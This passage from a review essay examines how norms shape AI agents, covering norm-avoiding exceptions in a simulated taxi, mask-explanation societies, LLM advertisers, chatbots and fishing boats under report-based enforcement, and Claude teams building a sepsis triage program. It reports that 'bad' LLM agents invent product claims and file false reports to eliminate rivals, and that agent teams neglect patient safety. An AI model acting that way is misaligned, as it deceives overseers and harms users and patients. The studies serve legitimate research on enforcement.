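Defining when the use of an exception counts as avoiding the norm is difficult. Alcaraz wants to allow it under either of two conditions. The first is that something outside the agent's control triggered the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent triggered the exception itself while pursuing a legitimate goal that it couldn't reach otherwise. But the printed definition counts an action as avoidance if *at least one* of these conditions fails. Someone who adopts a dog out of love for dogs fails the first condition, because they chose to adopt,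 yet Alcaraz considers their walks unobjectionable. The definition seems to need "both conditions fail" instead. Alcaraz's remedy for avoidance is to have the agent also learn when its own actions will switch a norm off, and use this in choosing what to do.

Alcaraz compares two versions of the taxi, both with norms, so the comparison does not directly show what it would have done without them. Two results suggest indirectly that the norms kept the taxi from doing something it would otherwise have learned to do. During training, the taxi learned that it earned more by picking up a passenger on the road, then stopped doing this as it learned to avoid violations, and its average reward fell for a while. In a different layout, a version that tolerated one violation took a short cut over the pavement, while the strict version did not.

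### Agents that explain themselves

The taxi's exceptions were fixed in advance, but people often justify an exception on the spot, such as when someone without a mask tells a colleague that the office is safe. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, built simulated agents that do this. In their method, Exanna, an agent tailors its explanation to its own values and the listener's. Someone with eczema who dislikes masks doesn't need to mention her skin to a colleague who cares about health, because the low risk of infection is enough to justify not wearing one.

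The simulation has 200 agents who meet at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic, and decide whether to wear masks. Half value only health and half value only freedom, which here means acting on their own preferences. When two agents meet, one gives the reasons for its decision, and the other accepts them if it would have made the same decision with that information. Tzeng and colleagues simulated three societies that differ only in what the agents share, running each ten times for 30,000 steps.

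| Measure | All information | Decision rules | Rules tailored to values (Exanna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | about 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Most of these differences are statistically significant, but two more accepted explanations in every hundred is a small gain. Tzeng and colleagues call the effect large, and they report the same effect sizes for accepted explanations as for payoffs, which looks like a copying mistake.

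In this simulation, a norm is any rule that at least 90% of the agents come to follow, which is closer to common practice. Nobody prescribes the norms, so there is no compliance rate to report. There is some evidence that behaviour changed, though. Only the Exanna society developed a norm of wearing a mask with a colleague at the office even if one would rather not. Exanna agents at first met more disapproval than the others, then learned to act against their own goals more often. All three societies can develop norms, so the comparison shows the effect of explanations rather than of having norms.

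The results are weak evidence about health, because an agent's payoff includes how safe it feels but nobody in the simulation gets infected. A society could therefore raise its average payoff partly because people accept each other's excuses. Privacy clearly improved, but mostly because the method deletes private facts that concern neither agent's values.

### Competing language models that report each other

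The agents discussed so far learned their behaviour from numbers. Language models can read a norm in ordinary words, which makes it easy to give them one but hard to predict how they will respond. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt placed language models in three simulated settings: advertisers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and boats fishing the same lake. They adapted the norms from Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's policies for users, and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

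Half the agents in each setting were "good" and half "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made one kind of bad agent by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising or fishing. They trained the matching good agents on sound advice and secure code. Both kinds had prompts that included the norms and instructions to follow them, but the bad agents broke the norms far more often, for example by inventing claims about products. This comparison doesn't address the second question, which requires varying the norms while holding the agent constant.

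When the system simply removed anyone reported, bad advertisers and chatbots filed many false reports without being trained to, and good agents in those settings disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing a greedy boat leaves more fish for everyone else. When Ye and Steinhardt instead told the bad agents to win at all costs, false reports wiped out most of the fishing community within three rounds.

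They then tried better ways of handling reports. A small language model can check each one, and the system can also remove people who make false reports. A third option is to give each reporter a reputation that affects how much its reports count:

`reputation = (2 + valid) / (3 + valid + k × (1 + 2 + … + false))`

"Valid" and "false" are the numbers of valid and false reports. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If *k* is 3, one false report lowers the reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. An agent can't easily repair its reputation with a few valid reports, since each new false report takes more of them to offset than the last.

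The table shows how well each method removed violators while keeping the rest, for the agents trained on bad advice. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Method | Advertisers | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation, equal penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
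| Reputation, growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The last method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters did very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes.

These scores show which agents get removed, but not whether the remaining agents behave better after seeing the list of removals. The effect on the values behind the norms is also unclear, because advertising rules exist partly to protect buyers, while the simulated users only vote for the posts they like best.

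*Restitution Over Deterrence* describes a fishing experiment that compares agents with and without formal enforcement. One greedy outsider could reduce the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. When the agents could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. This is closer to a test of the value, since the norm exists to protect the stock. But returning the fish repairs the damage whether or not the offender changes its behavior, so the improvement need not mean that the outsider learned to comply.

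### A safety document and somebody to act on it

Agents can neglect a norm even when they aren't competing. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), teams whose agents all work towards the same goal still make less safe choices than one agent working alone.

In the main task, the agents build a program that decides which patients in intensive care to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the program has to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost is then $1,445. The program therefore shows which goal the agents put first.

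Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. They used five versions of Anthropic's Claude and ran most combinations about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

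They then tried several remedies. In one, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with all the programmers before dividing up the work. In another, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team across all five models. The last column gives the share of the gain explained by whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

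| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Document and lead | 32 | 62% |

The document had an effect, but Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as modest and inconsistent between models. Only the document and the lead together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. This may be because the lead made it more likely that someone would test and repair the program, as the last column shows. The document did not, and seems to have worked by making each programmer a little more cautious about their own part.

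Formal norm languages usually specify whom a norm binds, and this experiment shows that this matters. A document that states what the system must achieve lets each programmer assume that someone else will do it. Neither the document nor telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety reliably helped, but naming one programmer as responsible did. Verdiesen's norms for an armed drone have the same weakness as the document, because they require transparency without specifying who must provide it.

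This is the strongest evidence in this area that a written norm changes what language models do, because the teams with and without the document are otherwise alike. The study also measures something close to the value itself, since a higher score means fewer missed cases of sepsis. But a program that treated all 100 patients, at $4,000 each, would get a perfect safety score, so the score can't distinguish good judgement from indiscriminate caution. Unnecessary treatment also carries risks.

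The results also vary with the task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Combining the document and the lead again worked best, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models come from one company, so the remedies may work differently with other companies' models.

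### Documents that set out a model's values

The safety specification covers one project, but companies that build language models also publish documents meant to guide a model in every conversation, some organised by value. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and in October 2026 OpenAI rearranged its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation of the five. Within OpenAI's firm boundaries, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that.

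OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In Van de Poel's hierarchy, this leaves more of the specification to the model. That makes sense for situations nobody foresaw, but it makes compliance harder to check. Anyone can see whether a model followed a rule about the length of its answers, but to judge whether it acted with care, someone first has to decide what care requires in that conversation.

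Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how well agents live up to a similar document, Anthropic's constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. Their agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some harmless, such as a car plant that wanted to manage its waste, and some not, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. Another Claude model rated each proposal from 1 to 7 on eight ethical dimensions taken from the constitution.

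With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than a single agent, whether their instructions were neutral or put business first. Adding an independent ethics lead brought the teams above the single agent, and combining the lead with a safety document worked best. Opus 4.7 showed some gap between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones. A model can therefore follow its developer's values reasonably well alone but less well in a team.

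The ratings depend on the judge, however, and a Claude model that shares a blind spot with the agents would not mark them down for it. The comparison also adds instructions on top of the constitution, which Anthropic uses in training every Claude model in the experiment. It therefore shows how far these models live up to the constitution in different arrangements, not how they would behave if Anthropic had never written it.

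### Where the norms came from

Of these agents, only the care robot has norms that come from a process for consulting the people it would serve. The other studies start from norms or values that researchers, institutions or programs supplied.

| Study | Source of the norms or values | Where the researchers observed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Calinescu and colleagues | A process for consulting stakeholders, with potential users and carers choosing the tasks | A formal model of a robot |
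| Varys and colleagues | Traffic rules, and habits learned from simulated drivers | A driving simulator |
| Alcaraz | Rules and exceptions that the researcher wrote | A simulated taxi |
| Tzeng and colleagues | Values that the researchers assigned to agents | A simulated society |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Published company policies and a fishing code | Language models in simulated markets and a fishery |
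| Srinivasan and colleagues | Goals in the task, and a document that a manager agent wrote | Programs and proposals by language models |

Studies that begin with people's values tend to stop before measuring what agents do. The 396 people who drew pie charts for a location app supplied their own value profiles, but researchers used these only to predict which request the participants would prefer. In the tax society, researchers traced values through to simulated outcomes, but they wrote the formulas for equality and fairness themselves.

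The separation is understandable, because consulting people properly takes months and a simulated society can run overnight. But success in one kind of work can't make up for missing evidence in the other. Srinivasan and colleagues show that a document can make a team more cautious, but their document came from a program that had read the task description. A group of nurses and former patients might have asked for something other than fewer missed cases, such as a doctor's review before anyone was sent home. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have followed that norm too.
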